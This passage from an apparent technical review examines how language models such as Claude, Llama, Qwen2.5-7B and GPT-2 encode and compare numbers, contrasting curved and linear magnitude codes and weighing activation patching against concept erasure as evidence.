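They found the rotation by looking at the head's weights. They trained probes for each character count and each line width, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe directions. In the residual stream, each count best matched the equal width, but the cosine never exceeded about 0.25. After the boundary head's linear maps, the cosine rose to almost 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

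They give two reasons for thinking that a curve serves the model better than a ray. The first is the rotation, which is impossible in one dimension because a linear map there can only stretch or shift a number. The second is that 150 distinguishable counts are hard to fit on one ray. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, all the vectors can have about the same length and still be far enough apart for the model to distinguish neighbouring counts.

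Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a way to mislead the model. Some of the heads that count characters attend from one line break to the previous one, but in files that record changes to code, they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting this marker into the aluminum text, without changing the length of the lines, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 inserted pairs of characters, most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly symbols from code, and they tended to be the ones that drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

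This is strong evidence that a model uses curves in a comparison, but it applies only partly to the maximum task. A boundary head detects one particular gap, and a few heads with different offsets cover the last part of a line. To name the larger of two numbers, a model needs the sign of the difference at every gap, from that between 49 and 50 to that between 10 and 99. Boundary heads would need many more offsets to cover that range.

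The last step of line breaking is much closer to the magnitude-direction view, because a single flat boundary is enough to tell whether the next word fits in the remaining characters. Claude seems to use strongly curved codes when the range is wide and something like a threshold on a difference when the range is narrow.

### Other models and other quantities

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B similar to the one in Claude. At layer 5, three dimensions capture 96.8% of the variance among the average activations for counts up to 150. As the count grows, these averages rotate in the plane of two of the dimensions and rise almost steadily along the third. Removing all three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

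Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by training a small set of additional weights to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix. This training did not use the correct line breaks, but it reduced the model's average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

The sharper helix explained only part of the improvement. Copying just the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers recovered much more of the improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the three helix coordinates. Llama needs these coordinates to break lines correctly, but most of its errors don't come from blur in the helix.

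The removal experiment took out the helix's steadily rising dimension together with the two that rotate, so it doesn't show which part matters. The model might rely on the rotation, as Claude's boundary heads do, or mainly on the rising dimension, which is a magnitude direction. Hindupur and colleagues find that in the maximum task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stores numbers on a curve but compares them along a line within it.

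Numbers in ordinary text may not form a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves like those in Claude in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table and the size of numbers in web text. For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each value and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages.

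Bracket depth and table columns needed only one dimension in the middle and later layers, and indentation needed two or three. Number size needed four or five, and the averages showed no clear order along the leading dimensions. In the two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also examined the 20 learned features that varied most with number size. Several responded to particular sizes, but none rose or fell steadily with size.

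Some attention heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the averages, as a rotation might. These heads kept the values in order for indentation but largely scrambled them for the size of numbers. Nothing in these results resembles Claude's boundary heads working on written numbers.

Bassi and Tomar nevertheless consider size linearly decodable in all three models. The evidence for this is moderate. Their probes reached an *R*² above 0.93 on the training text, but only 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69 on new text, even at the best layer of each model. Swapping the three leading dimensions between numbers of different sizes badly disrupted the probes. As Bassi and Tomar point out, this shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the models' output depends on it.

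The study labelled each number only by its order of magnitude, so 3 belongs to group 0, 32 to group 1 and 320 to group 2. Numbers in different groups also differ in length and typical use, since many four-digit numbers are years and many single digits are counts. The four or five dimensions may partly reflect those differences rather than size. Numbers such as 32 and 60 fall into the same group, so the study provides no evidence about how a model tells them apart.

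## The view that magnitudes are linear but compared piece by piece: Qwen2.5-7B

A model can't choose between 32 and 60 by order of magnitude alone, because both numbers have two digits. Hindupur and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes this kind of choice, from the digits of the first number to the digits of the answer. According to the piecewise view, which is based on their results, the model represents sizes along lines, but its neurons compare them one range at a time.

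### The prompt and the test pairs

In the maximum task, an instruction to answer "in the following format with a single answer" comes before the solved example and the unfinished sentence. Every prompt with two-digit numbers has 36 tokens, and the digits are always at the same positions.

Each test uses three numbers, *a* > *b* > *r*, at least 10 apart and with different leading digits. The clean prompt contains *a* and *b*, and the corrupted prompt has *r* in place of *a*, as in the earlier patch from (99, 61) into (12, 61). Hindupur and colleagues ran 400 tests with the changed number first and the same 400 with it second. They used 128 other examples to fit directions and rank neurons.

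A successful patch makes Qwen answer *r* rather than *a*. For example, when the clean pair is (60, 10) and the corrupted pair is (3, 10), it answers 3. The patch transfers the position of the larger number (first), but not its value. Qwen computes this position before it writes any digits, then copies the number in that position.

### From two numbers to a plane

At the last digit of the first number, the layer-13 activations for different numbers lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction there, *u*, that controls the comparison. Swapping only the projection onto *u* gave the predicted answer in 94% of held-out tests. Retraining from a different random start gave almost the same direction (cosine 0.99) and the same score.

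Head 14 in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the last digit of the second number. The head attends to the first number whatever its value, unlike head 7.10 in GPT-2, whose attention changes with the year. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to make the scale nonlinear during copying.

At the second number's last digit, the model represents the sizes of the two numbers along different directions. Hindupur and colleagues used DAS to find *v*₁, the direction along which head 14 writes the first number. For the second number, they used *v*₂, the direction of greatest variance in layer 13. These two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.08). Since *u* is much more closely aligned with *v*₂, the head rotates the first number's direction away from the second's as it copies, which keeps the two sizes from merging into a sum.

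The sum of the two codes places each pair of numbers at a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. To test whether the position on this plane controls the answer, Hindupur and colleagues set its two coordinates to the averages for numbers from 15 to 95 in steps of 10. The probability that Qwen named the first number changed mainly as the point moved across the line.

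The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of swaps at successive stages, scored on the first digit Qwen wrote. A dash marks a swap that was not evaluated.

| Part of the activation swapped | IIA when the first number changes | IIA when the second number changes |
|---|---|---|
| *u*, at the first number | 0.940 | – |
| *v*₁, in the output of head 14 only | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| *v*₁, after all the attention heads of layer 14 | 0.710 | – |
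| *v*₂, in layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| *v*₁ and *v*₂, as two separate swaps | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂, after the attention heads of layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole activation, after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

Swapping the plane, only two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, has almost as much effect as swapping the whole activation at that position. The zeros are also reassuring, since swapping the unchanged number's direction should have no effect.

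Some of the scores don't fit this simple path. The swap along *v*₁ works much better after all the heads of layer 14 than in head 14's output alone, so other components must also bring in the first number's size. Adding the swap along *v*₂ raises the score from 0.460 to 0.675 even when the second number is the same in both runs, which can happen only if the projection onto *v*₂ already depends slightly on the first number. Hindupur and colleagues also found that a direction trained at the second number in layer 13 partly encoded the outcome of the comparison. So Qwen seems to start comparing the numbers before head 14 copies anything.

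A further puzzle concerns *u*. When they swapped the whole layer-13 activation at the first number, Qwen wrote the predicted first digit in only 7.2% of tests, although this swap includes the one along *u*. The rest of the activation must therefore work against the change. So *u* can control the comparison, but later layers probably read more than *u* from this position in a normal run. (DAS can also find directions that change an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.)

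The numbers Qwen wrote after a patch are the clearest evidence that these directions carry size rather than a complete set of digits. In one test, Hindupur and colleagues patched the whole layer-13 activation at the last digit of the second number from (55, 70) into (55, 33). Qwen answered 30, taking the 3 from the untouched first digit of 33 and the 0 from the patched position, which now held the last digit of 70. Over all the tests, patches of this kind gave the right first digit 98% of the time but the right whole number only 11.5% of the time. For patches along *v*₂ alone, the two scores were almost equal, at 79% and 78.5%. Moving the second number along *v*₂ changes its apparent size without changing the last digit that Qwen writes.

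### Neurons that compare part of the range

To find where Qwen uses the plane, Hindupur and colleagues swapped it while freezing the output of one later MLP block at a time. This pointed to the MLP blocks of layers 14 and 15, which have 37,888 neurons in total. They then estimated how much of the swap's effect passes through each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's logits change with that activation. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did.

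They then swapped the plane again while holding these 12 neurons at the values they had without the swap, and the IIA fell substantially. Much of the plane's effect on the answer therefore passes through 12 of almost 38,000 neurons, although they do not claim that Qwen would fail without these neurons.

Hindupur and colleagues mapped each neuron's activation over a grid of number pairs. In layer 14, neuron 6150 responds when the pair falls in a particular region of the grid. Neuron 9459 compares the two numbers, but only over a limited range. Other neurons in the layer can respond when the numbers are close together. The six neurons in layer 15 cover the whole range. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise.

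Qwen's neurons can select a range and compare within it because each has two inputs, which it multiplies together:

*n* = SiLU(*x* · *w*_gate) × (*x* · *w*_in), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The SiLU function is close to zero when its input *z* is well below zero, and close to *z* when *z* is large. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. If the gate opens only for some pairs of numbers, and the second factor is the difference between the two positions, the neuron compares only those pairs.

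Two made-up neurons show how this works. Let each number's position be the number divided by 10, and let the second factor be the second number's position minus the first's. Neuron A's gate input is the sum of the two positions minus 10, so it opens for pairs that add up to more than 100. Neuron B's gate input has the opposite sign.

| Pair | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (61, 99) | 22.7 | −0.1 | 22.7 |
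| (99, 61) | −22.7 | 0.1 | −22.7 |
| (12, 61) | −0.8 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| (49, 50) | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Neuron A compares 61 with 99 correctly but gives a weak, wrong signal for 12 and 61. Neuron B corrects this, and the sum of the two signals has the right sign for every pair that doesn't add up to 100. A later neuron could use that sum to compare numbers over the whole range. The signal for 49 and 50 is tiny because the numbers are close and both gates are nearly closed. A real model would need more neurons to cover such gaps.

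Some neurons also respond most strongly to a particular range of single numbers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 17 models and found that all of them have neurons whose activation peaks at a middle value. But in Qwen models, such neurons were rare or absent among the 30 most strongly tuned to number. The activation of most of those 30 simply rises or falls with the number. This fits the view that Qwen encodes magnitude along a line and divides the range into pieces when it compares numbers.

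The layer-15 neurons write their result along a single direction, and that result takes one of two values depending on which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues trained a version of this direction on tests in which the first number changed. It scored 1.000 on new tests of that kind but 0.655 when the second number changed. If the answer depended only on this direction, the trained version should have worked equally well in both cases.

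### One pair from start to finish

The pair (12, 61) shows how the parts fit together:

1. By layer 13, the activation at the 2 of 12 has a low projection onto *u*. The activation at the 1 of 61 has a middling projection onto *v*₂.
2. In layer 14, head 14 attends from the 1 of 61 to the first number and adds its size along *v*₁. The activation now marks a point on the plane with a low first coordinate and a middling second one.
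3. The layer-14 neurons that cover this part of the plane respond.
4. The layer-15 neurons combine these responses. Their activations are positive, because the second number is larger.
5. They write this result along the answer direction. Later layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and Qwen copies the second number, writing 6 and then 1.

Now suppose the experimenter swaps in the projection onto *u* from a clean run on (99, 61). The point moves to the other side of the line, the layer-15 neurons become negative, and Qwen copies the first number, 12. Swapping in *v*₁, the plane or the answer direction from the same run also gives 12.

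With the order reversed, swapping either *v*₂ or the plane from (61, 99) into (61, 12) makes Qwen write 12. Qwen still writes 61 when the swap uses the answer direction trained on changes to the first number.

A few patches produced strange numbers. After a swap along *v*₂ from (44, 90) into (44, 11), Qwen wrote 111, which is the second number with an extra digit. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that moving activations along a straight line produces unnatural outputs because it takes them off the curve where real activations lie. This problem was small in Qwen's comparisons, where scoring the whole number instead of its first digit lowered the results for *v*₂ and the plane by less than one percentage point.

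### Three numbers

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen prompts with three numbers and found a signal, or flag, at each number after the first that indicates whether that number is the largest so far. Qwen therefore starts comparing before the last number, rather than comparing all three at once.

For 40, 70 and 55, the flag at 70 is positive because 70 is larger than 40, and the flag at 55 is negative. For 40, 70 and 90, both flags are positive, so the latest positive flag marks the answer. For 70, 40 and 55, both flags are negative, so the answer must be the first number. At the third number, Qwen also computes whether the first is the largest.

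The flag at the second number comes from the two-number mechanism. For the flag at the third, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 copy over the sizes of the first and second numbers. The activation then contains the sum of three codes:

*x* = *v*₁ *f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂ *f*₂(*y*₂) + *v*₃ *f*₃(*y*₃).

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three numbers, each *f* is the scale for the corresponding number, and the *v*s are new directions fitted for this task. As before, layer-14 neurons compare the numbers over limited regions, which are now three-dimensional, and the result lies along one direction in layer 15.

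In layer 20, a head at the final token attends to the position of the largest number. Two dimensions of the activation there are enough to separate the three possible answers, and swapping them had the same effect as swapping the whole activation. Hindupur and colleagues did not establish how the head finds that position, but they suggest that Qwen may check the flags backwards from the last number and stop at the first positive one.

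The causal evidence is weaker than for two numbers. When they changed the first or second of the three numbers, patches at the third number's position almost never changed the answer, and the IIA was close to zero. They therefore measured position recovery, which is the patch's effect on the logits:

PR = (*D*_patched − *D*_corrupted) / (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupted).

*D* is the logit of *r*, the number the patch should make Qwen choose, minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's right answer. A positive score shows that the patch pushed Qwen towards the predicted answer, even if Qwen still wrote the original one. By this measure, each number's direction had an effect at the third number's position, but the effect was small for the second number. Qwen probably relies instead on the flag it has already computed at the second number.

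### Whether leading digits could explain the results

The patching tests used only pairs of two-digit numbers at least 10 apart. The numbers in such pairs always have different leading digits, so the tests left out the hardest comparisons. Of the 4,005 pairs of two-digit numbers, 765 are less than 10 apart. These include 405 pairs that share a leading digit, such as 61 and 68, and 360 that don't, such as 49 and 50.

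If the direction *u* held only the leading digit, so that 12, 15 and 19 all had the same position, the predicted result of every swap in the tests would be the same. Even over all two-digit pairs, a model that compared leading digits and guessed when they matched would be right 95% of the time. Qwen makes no mistakes on these pairs, so some part of it must compare the last digits. The patching tests don't show whether it uses the same directions and neurons to do so.

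The leading digit is probably available where Qwen makes the comparison. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that when a model splits a number into several tokens, a probe on the last token can recover the token just before it with 99% accuracy. A model could therefore read off the 6 in 61 at the token for the 1, without using a magnitude.

The maps of the neurons' activations provide somewhat better evidence, because they include pairs with the same leading digit. Hindupur and colleagues used 23 values for each number, from 11 to 99 in steps of 4. But only 38 of the 506 combinations of two different numbers (7.5%) share a leading digit. If a layer-15 neuron compared only leading digits, its map would differ from a perfect comparison in those 38 cells. Hindupur and colleagues describe the real neurons as nearly perfect, so that many errors is unlikely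 but possible. The maps also show only when a neuron is active, not whether its activity decides the answer for 61 and 68.

The tests with three-digit numbers don't solve the problem either, because the numbers compared were always at least 100 apart, so their leading digits again always differed. The tests also covered only the directions for individual numbers, not the plane or the comparator neurons. Two training runs for *u* reached IIAs of 0.86 and 0.80, and the cosine between the resulting directions was 0.82, so the direction is less clearly determined than for two-digit numbers.

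Hindupur and colleagues' published examples suggest that closer pairs may be harder to flip. In the two-number tests, swaps along *u*, *v*₁, *v*₂ or the plane sometimes left Qwen's answer unchanged. In all the failures they list, the clean numbers are less than 20 apart, as with 70 and 55 or 89 and 71. They chose the examples to include mistakes, so the list doesn't give a failure rate, and some equally close pairs did flip. Still, we would expect this pattern if most comparisons depended on rough size and close ones depended partly on something else.

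Other models also seem to hold more precise information about a comparison than a probe for each number's size can recover. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained regressions to predict each number's logarithm from a model's activations, then compared the predictions. For numbers within about 15% of each other, this method did no better than guessing. Probes trained directly on which number was larger generally did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. A model's own readout of size could be more precise than the regressions, so these results don't show that close comparisons use digits.

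A patching test could settle the matter for Qwen. The clean pair might be (68, 64) and the corrupted pair (61, 64), with 61 as the predicted answer. The answer would start with 6 either way, so the experimenter would have to score the whole number. Hindupur and colleagues already scored the whole number for their other patches, and the scores for single directions barely changed.

### The same task in other forms and models

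The evidence for the complete two-number mechanism comes from one model, one prompt and one operation. The mechanism might differ in another model given the same prompt, or in Qwen when it is asked about the smaller number.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six models on a related task, answering questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They patched activations between each prompt and a copy with the two numbers swapped. In all six models, patching the first digit of each number changed the logits. This is consistent with the models comparing leading digits, but also with them comparing whole magnitudes, because the leading digit contributes most to a number's magnitude.

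Bhardia and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with the answer yes became separable from prompts with the answer no only after layer 18. They conclude that an attention head in that layer creates the greater-than signal. Hindupur and colleagues place the comparison in layers 14 and 15, but the two findings may be compatible. Bhardia and colleagues measured the heads' effects at the final token, where a result stored at the second number would not appear until a head copied it there. The layer-18 head could be moving an answer that earlier neurons had already computed.

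In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, unlike in the Qwen models, the two kinds of prompt were already separable before the layer with the most influential head, and the effects were spread more evenly over many heads. A mechanism that depends on one copying head and 12 neurons may therefore be specific to Qwen.

### Agreement and disagreement with the other views

The Qwen study supports much of the magnitude-direction view. It finds that each number's size is encoded along a direction, that moving along this direction changes the answer, and that two such directions are enough to control most of the comparisons tested. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' experiments on the same model, edits to the second person's encoded birth year stopped affecting the answers at around layer 16, just after the point where Hindupur and colleagues find the comparison's result on its own direction. This agreement in timing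 is only suggestive, because Qwen answered at most 58.1% of the birth-year questions correctly.

The two views differ on the readout. A straight line across the plane separates the two answers, but a single threshold on the difference can still misplace the boundary if the two scales bend differently. Comparing range by range would then help. In the earlier example of mismatched scales, raising the single threshold still left the boundary up to 12 numbers off. If three ranges of the first number each have their own weights and threshold, the largest error falls to about 2.5. With six ranges it falls below 1, and every pair of whole numbers is compared correctly. This would explain Qwen's layer-14 neurons only if its two scales differ in shape.

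Sasaki and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base are slight evidence for several cut-offs. When they predicted the model's preferences between lengths from whether the numeral and unit differences passed various cut-offs, they got an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.82 when they used only the signs of the differences.

As Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2, individual neurons in Qwen respond over part of the range, and their combined outputs produce the comparison. A piecewise comparison with small enough ranges would be a lookup table, but Qwen's twelve neurons are far too few to store 8,010 separate answers, and swapping positions on the plane changes its answers as an ordered code predicts. The task may explain part of the difference between the models, since GPT-2 has to compare the start year with every candidate at once.

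Hindupur and colleagues also find that Qwen's numbers lie on a curve, so their disagreement with the curve view is about what the model uses to compare numbers. They chose their title as a reply to Gurnee and colleagues' paper on line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each finding could be right for its own task, since Claude's boundary heads have to detect one particular gap, while Qwen needs only the sign of the difference.

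Separate codes for digits are harder to rule out. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models use different circuits for different digit positions in simple arithmetic, and Qwen must keep track of digits to write its answer. The swaps along *v*₂ separate a number's size from its last digit, but none of the tests separates its size from its leading digit. The results would be much the same if Qwen ordered numbers by their leading digits along *u*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ and used other parts of the activation to break ties.

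## Whether the direction is used: patching against erasing

Swapping a number's position along a direction changes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers, and editing encoded birth years changes answers in Llama models. Removing information about the order of the start years, however, hurt GPT-2's performance only slightly. These results are compatible because a swap gives the model a wrong number, whereas erasure gives it no number.

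Patching the magnitude direction can flip a model's answer even when erasing the direction leaves the answer correct. Suppose a model adds two signals and names the first number as larger if the sum is above zero. The magnitude direction contributes +3 when the first number is larger and −3 when it is smaller, and the leading digits contribute +2 or −2 in the same way. For 99 and 61, the sum is 5. Patching the magnitude signal to −3 brings the sum to −1, which flips the answer. Erasing the magnitude signal leaves the +2 from the leading digits, so the answer stays correct.

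### Erasing the start year from GPT-2

In the first of two kinds of removal, Hanna and colleagues deleted the dimensions in which principal component analysis had shown the start years in order, and GPT-2's performance changed little. Their plots used two dimensions, while GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768, and a curve can extend well beyond the two dimensions in which it is widest. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve for character counts took up six dimensions, and removing all six made the model much worse at placing line breaks.

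Hanna and colleagues then applied LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use, to the output of attention heads. GPT-2's main score, the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest, fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. They conclude that the ordered information may not fully explain how GPT-2 compares years.

A score of 64.7% is hard to interpret because a model that did not use the start year could also reach it. Always answering 82 would be right for 80 of the 97 start years from 02 to 98 and wrong for 17, which gives (80 − 17)/97, or 65%. If GPT-2 treated every war as starting in mid-century and spread its answers evenly over 51 to 70, it would score only about 21%. This second behavior seems more likely in a model that has lost the start year, so much of the information probably survived. Cutoff sharpness would be a better test, since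 it is close to zero for any model that does not use the start year.

### What LEACE removes

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a category if and only if the average activation is the same for every category. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes these averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance.

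For a numeric quantity, the condition is that no entry of the activation covaries with it. Let *c* be the list of covariances between the entries and the number, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and *μ* their average. If Σ has an inverse, the edit is

*x*′ = *x* − *c* · [*c*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)] / [*c*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *c*].

The fraction estimates the number's position along the ordinary regression direction, and the edit subtracts that amount along *c*. The edit removes one dimension, and the guarantee covers only least-squares regression.

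Erasing the year as one of 97 categories is much more drastic, since it can remove up to 96 dimensions. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 dimensions, so this version could replace a head's whole output with its average. Hanna and colleagues say they removed "linearly-extractable" information about the start year, which could mean either version.

An example with five start years on an arc shows why the choice matters. The years are spaced equally from −80 to 80 degrees, with the sine of the angle as the first coordinate and the cosine as the second.

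| Start year | Original position | After erasing the year as a number | After erasing the year as a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (−0.98, 0.17) | (0, 0.17) | (0, 0.58) |
| 30 | (−0.64, 0.77) | (0, 0.77) | (0, 0.58) |
| 50 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.58) |
| 70 | (0.64, 0.77) | (0, 0.77) | (0, 0.58) |
| 90 | (0.98, 0.17) | (0, 0.17) | (0, 0.58) |

After numeric erasure, the best linear prediction of the year is the same for every point. But a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 on the second coordinate still separates 30, 50 and 70 from 10 and 90. It can't distinguish 10 from 90, so GPT-2 would need other information to determine which half of the century the year is in. If the curve bends through more dimensions, every year could still have a distinct position after erasure.

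Category erasure moves all five points to the same place, so curvature can't preserve the information. But real activations for one start year also vary with the noun and the century, so groups with equal averages may not overlap completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of two groups with equal averages. For example, one group might score −1 nine times and 9 once, and the other 1 nine times and −9 once. Both groups average zero, yet a member of the second scores higher in 81% of pairs, a difference that a threshold could use.

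### Why erasure may have done little harm

The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 doesn't use the order. Its heads copy something like a label for the start year, and numeric erasure would remove only one dimension of that label. Neurons that respond to the label could still retrieve the right end years, as the lookup-table view predicts. Category erasure would destroy the label as well as the order, so a small drop after it would not favour the lookup-table view.

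The number may also reach the MLP blocks by another path. Seven heads in the circuit, in layers 5 to 9, attend to the start year, and an edit that misses one of them leaves a copy in place. Deleting dimensions from the input to MLP 8 doesn't stop head 9.1 from copying the year again in the next layer. GPT-2 does depend on something these heads carry. When Hanna and colleagues replaced what the heads copy with content from a prompt whose start year ended in 01, the circuit's performance broke down entirely. But this swap sent the same wrong number along all the paths at once.

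A third possibility is that later components make up for the loss. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that parts of a model normally inactive on a task can become active when an experimenter removes an earlier part. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the hydra effect. If it happens in GPT-2, the heads could matter a great deal in a normal run even though erasing their information has little effect.

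Finally, the code may be curved, as on the arc, so that numeric erasure leaves information that neurons can use. These explanations predict different results in further experiments:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 doesn't use the order | Move the start year from 32 to 60 along the magnitude direction on every path | The cutoff stays at 32 |
| Other paths carry the number | Erase the year from the output of every head that copies it | A much larger loss |
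| Later components compensate | Repeat the erasure with the components outside the circuit fixed at their normal outputs | A larger loss than without fixing them |
| The code is curved | Erase the year as a category instead of a number | A larger loss |

More than one explanation could be true. A curved code copied by seven heads would be hard to erase even without any compensation.

### How a trained direction can mislead

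Patching has the opposite weakness, because it can find an effect that plays no part in the model's normal computation. The risk is greatest when the experimenter trains the direction, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). For the maximum task, Hindupur and colleagues trained each of their DAS directions in the following way, with Qwen's own weights fixed:

1. Start with a random direction.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, with the projection along this direction taken from the clean prompt.
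3. Compare the logit of the first digit that the hypothesis predicts with the logit of the first digit Qwen would otherwise write. The loss is small when the predicted digit is much more likely.
4. Adjust the direction to reduce the loss, and repeat for 100 steps.

The procedure favors any direction that changes the answer, whether or not it encodes a number's size. With few examples, it can also fit coincidences in the data. A direction in Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 entries, more than enough to fit the 16 examples in Hindupur and colleagues' early attempt, which did much worse on new examples. Testing on new examples reveals this overfitting, but it does not reveal a direction that changes the answer on every example without encoding size.

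Makelov and colleagues describe a shortcut that combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but has the same value in both prompts. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for 10 and (9, 0) for 90, and later layers read only the second coordinate, treating the number as large if it exceeds 2. The first coordinate tracks magnitude perfectly, but because the later layers don't read it, swapping the whole activation for 10 with the one for 90 doesn't change the output.

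If we now swap only the projection onto (1, 1)/√2, the patched activation is (1, 0) + (4, 4) = (5, 4), because the two projections differ by 8/√2. The second coordinate is now 4, a value it never takes in a normal run, and the model treats 10 as large. This change in the second coordinate comes from a difference in the first. DAS would find this direction, because swapping along it changes the answer.

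The risk depends on where the experimenter patches. An MLP block has far more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons and 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions among the neuron activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction is likely to exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate a feature. On a task that requires GPT-2 small to choose the right name, DAS found a misleading direction in an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider the residual stream safer, and found a direction there that held up when they traced how the model used it.

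Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute how much this shows. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on settling the definition. It compares the effect of swapping along a trained direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In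 the example above, the swap along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second coordinate by 4, the swap along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 4, and the whole swap has no effect.

Patching can also inflate the effect of a direction that the model does use. If later layers added the two coordinates with equal weight, the whole swap would raise their total by 8. Swapping only along the best single direction would raise it by about 9.7, and swapping along the perpendicular direction would lower it by about 1.7. An effect larger than that of the whole swap is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated a quantity more cleanly.

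Tanyel and Ayvaz measured trained directions on 90 tasks in 14 models, mostly about grammar, sentiment, names and facts rather than number comparison. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS at the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. The training used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, until the predicted answer is nearly certain. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that the training target was the effect of replacing the input. This partly supports Wu and colleagues, since much of the problem came from the training. But cross-entropy is the usual loss for DAS, and Hindupur and colleagues used it for Qwen.

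### How the Qwen directions fare

At the first number, swapping along the direction *u* produces the predicted answer far more often than swapping the whole activation. The direction therefore does badly on Tanyel and Ayvaz's check, and its high score is weak evidence that Qwen normally relies on it.

A smaller concern is that only 81% of the length of *v*₁, the direction along which head 14 brings in the first number's size, lies in the space the head can write to. DAS was not restricted to that space. Each swap along *v*₁ therefore also changes the residual stream in a way that head 14 never does by itself, so a dormant direction could contribute to the swap's effect.

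The evidence at the second number's position is stronger. Whichever number changes, swapping the plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ works almost as well as swapping the whole activation after layer 14, but no better. The direction *v*₂ also scores below the whole activation at its layer, and it came from principal component analysis, so no training objective could have inflated its score. Interchange intervention accuracy can miss an effect larger than that of swapping the whole activation, because it records whether the answer changed, not how far the logits moved. Still, the scores are consistent with the model using the plane to compare the numbers.

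Hindupur and colleagues present most of their evidence as showing that these directions and neurons are sufficient for the task. They don't claim that Qwen needs them, because it might still solve the task by other paths without them. They cite the hydra effect as an example. They also acknowledge that DAS may find shortcuts, though the heads and neurons they traced reduce this concern.

The freezing experiment, for example, showed that swapping the plane has its effect largely through the 12 comparator neurons, but not that Qwen needs those neurons to compare two numbers.

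To test that, they ran a separate experiment in which they set the 12 activations to zero while Qwen wrote its answer, either at every token or only at the last digit of the final number. They scored the whole number Qwen wrote. The prompts contained between 2 and 20 numbers, with 200 prompts for each length, and two random sets of 12 neurons served as controls. Zero is a sensible value for the layer-15 neurons, whose sign gives the answer, because it favours neither number.

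A large loss of accuracy in this test would show only that Qwen depends on the neurons, since zeroing them leaves both numbers' positions in the residual stream. Unchanged accuracy wouldn't rule out that Qwen uses the magnitude directions, because other neurons among the 37,888 in the two layers could read the same plane.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would erase the magnitude directions on every path and then put them back. Belrose and colleagues have done the erasing for part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They removed it from the input to every layer, working from the first layer to the last. An edit in one layer changes what later layers receive, so they fitted each edit to activations that already included the earlier edits.

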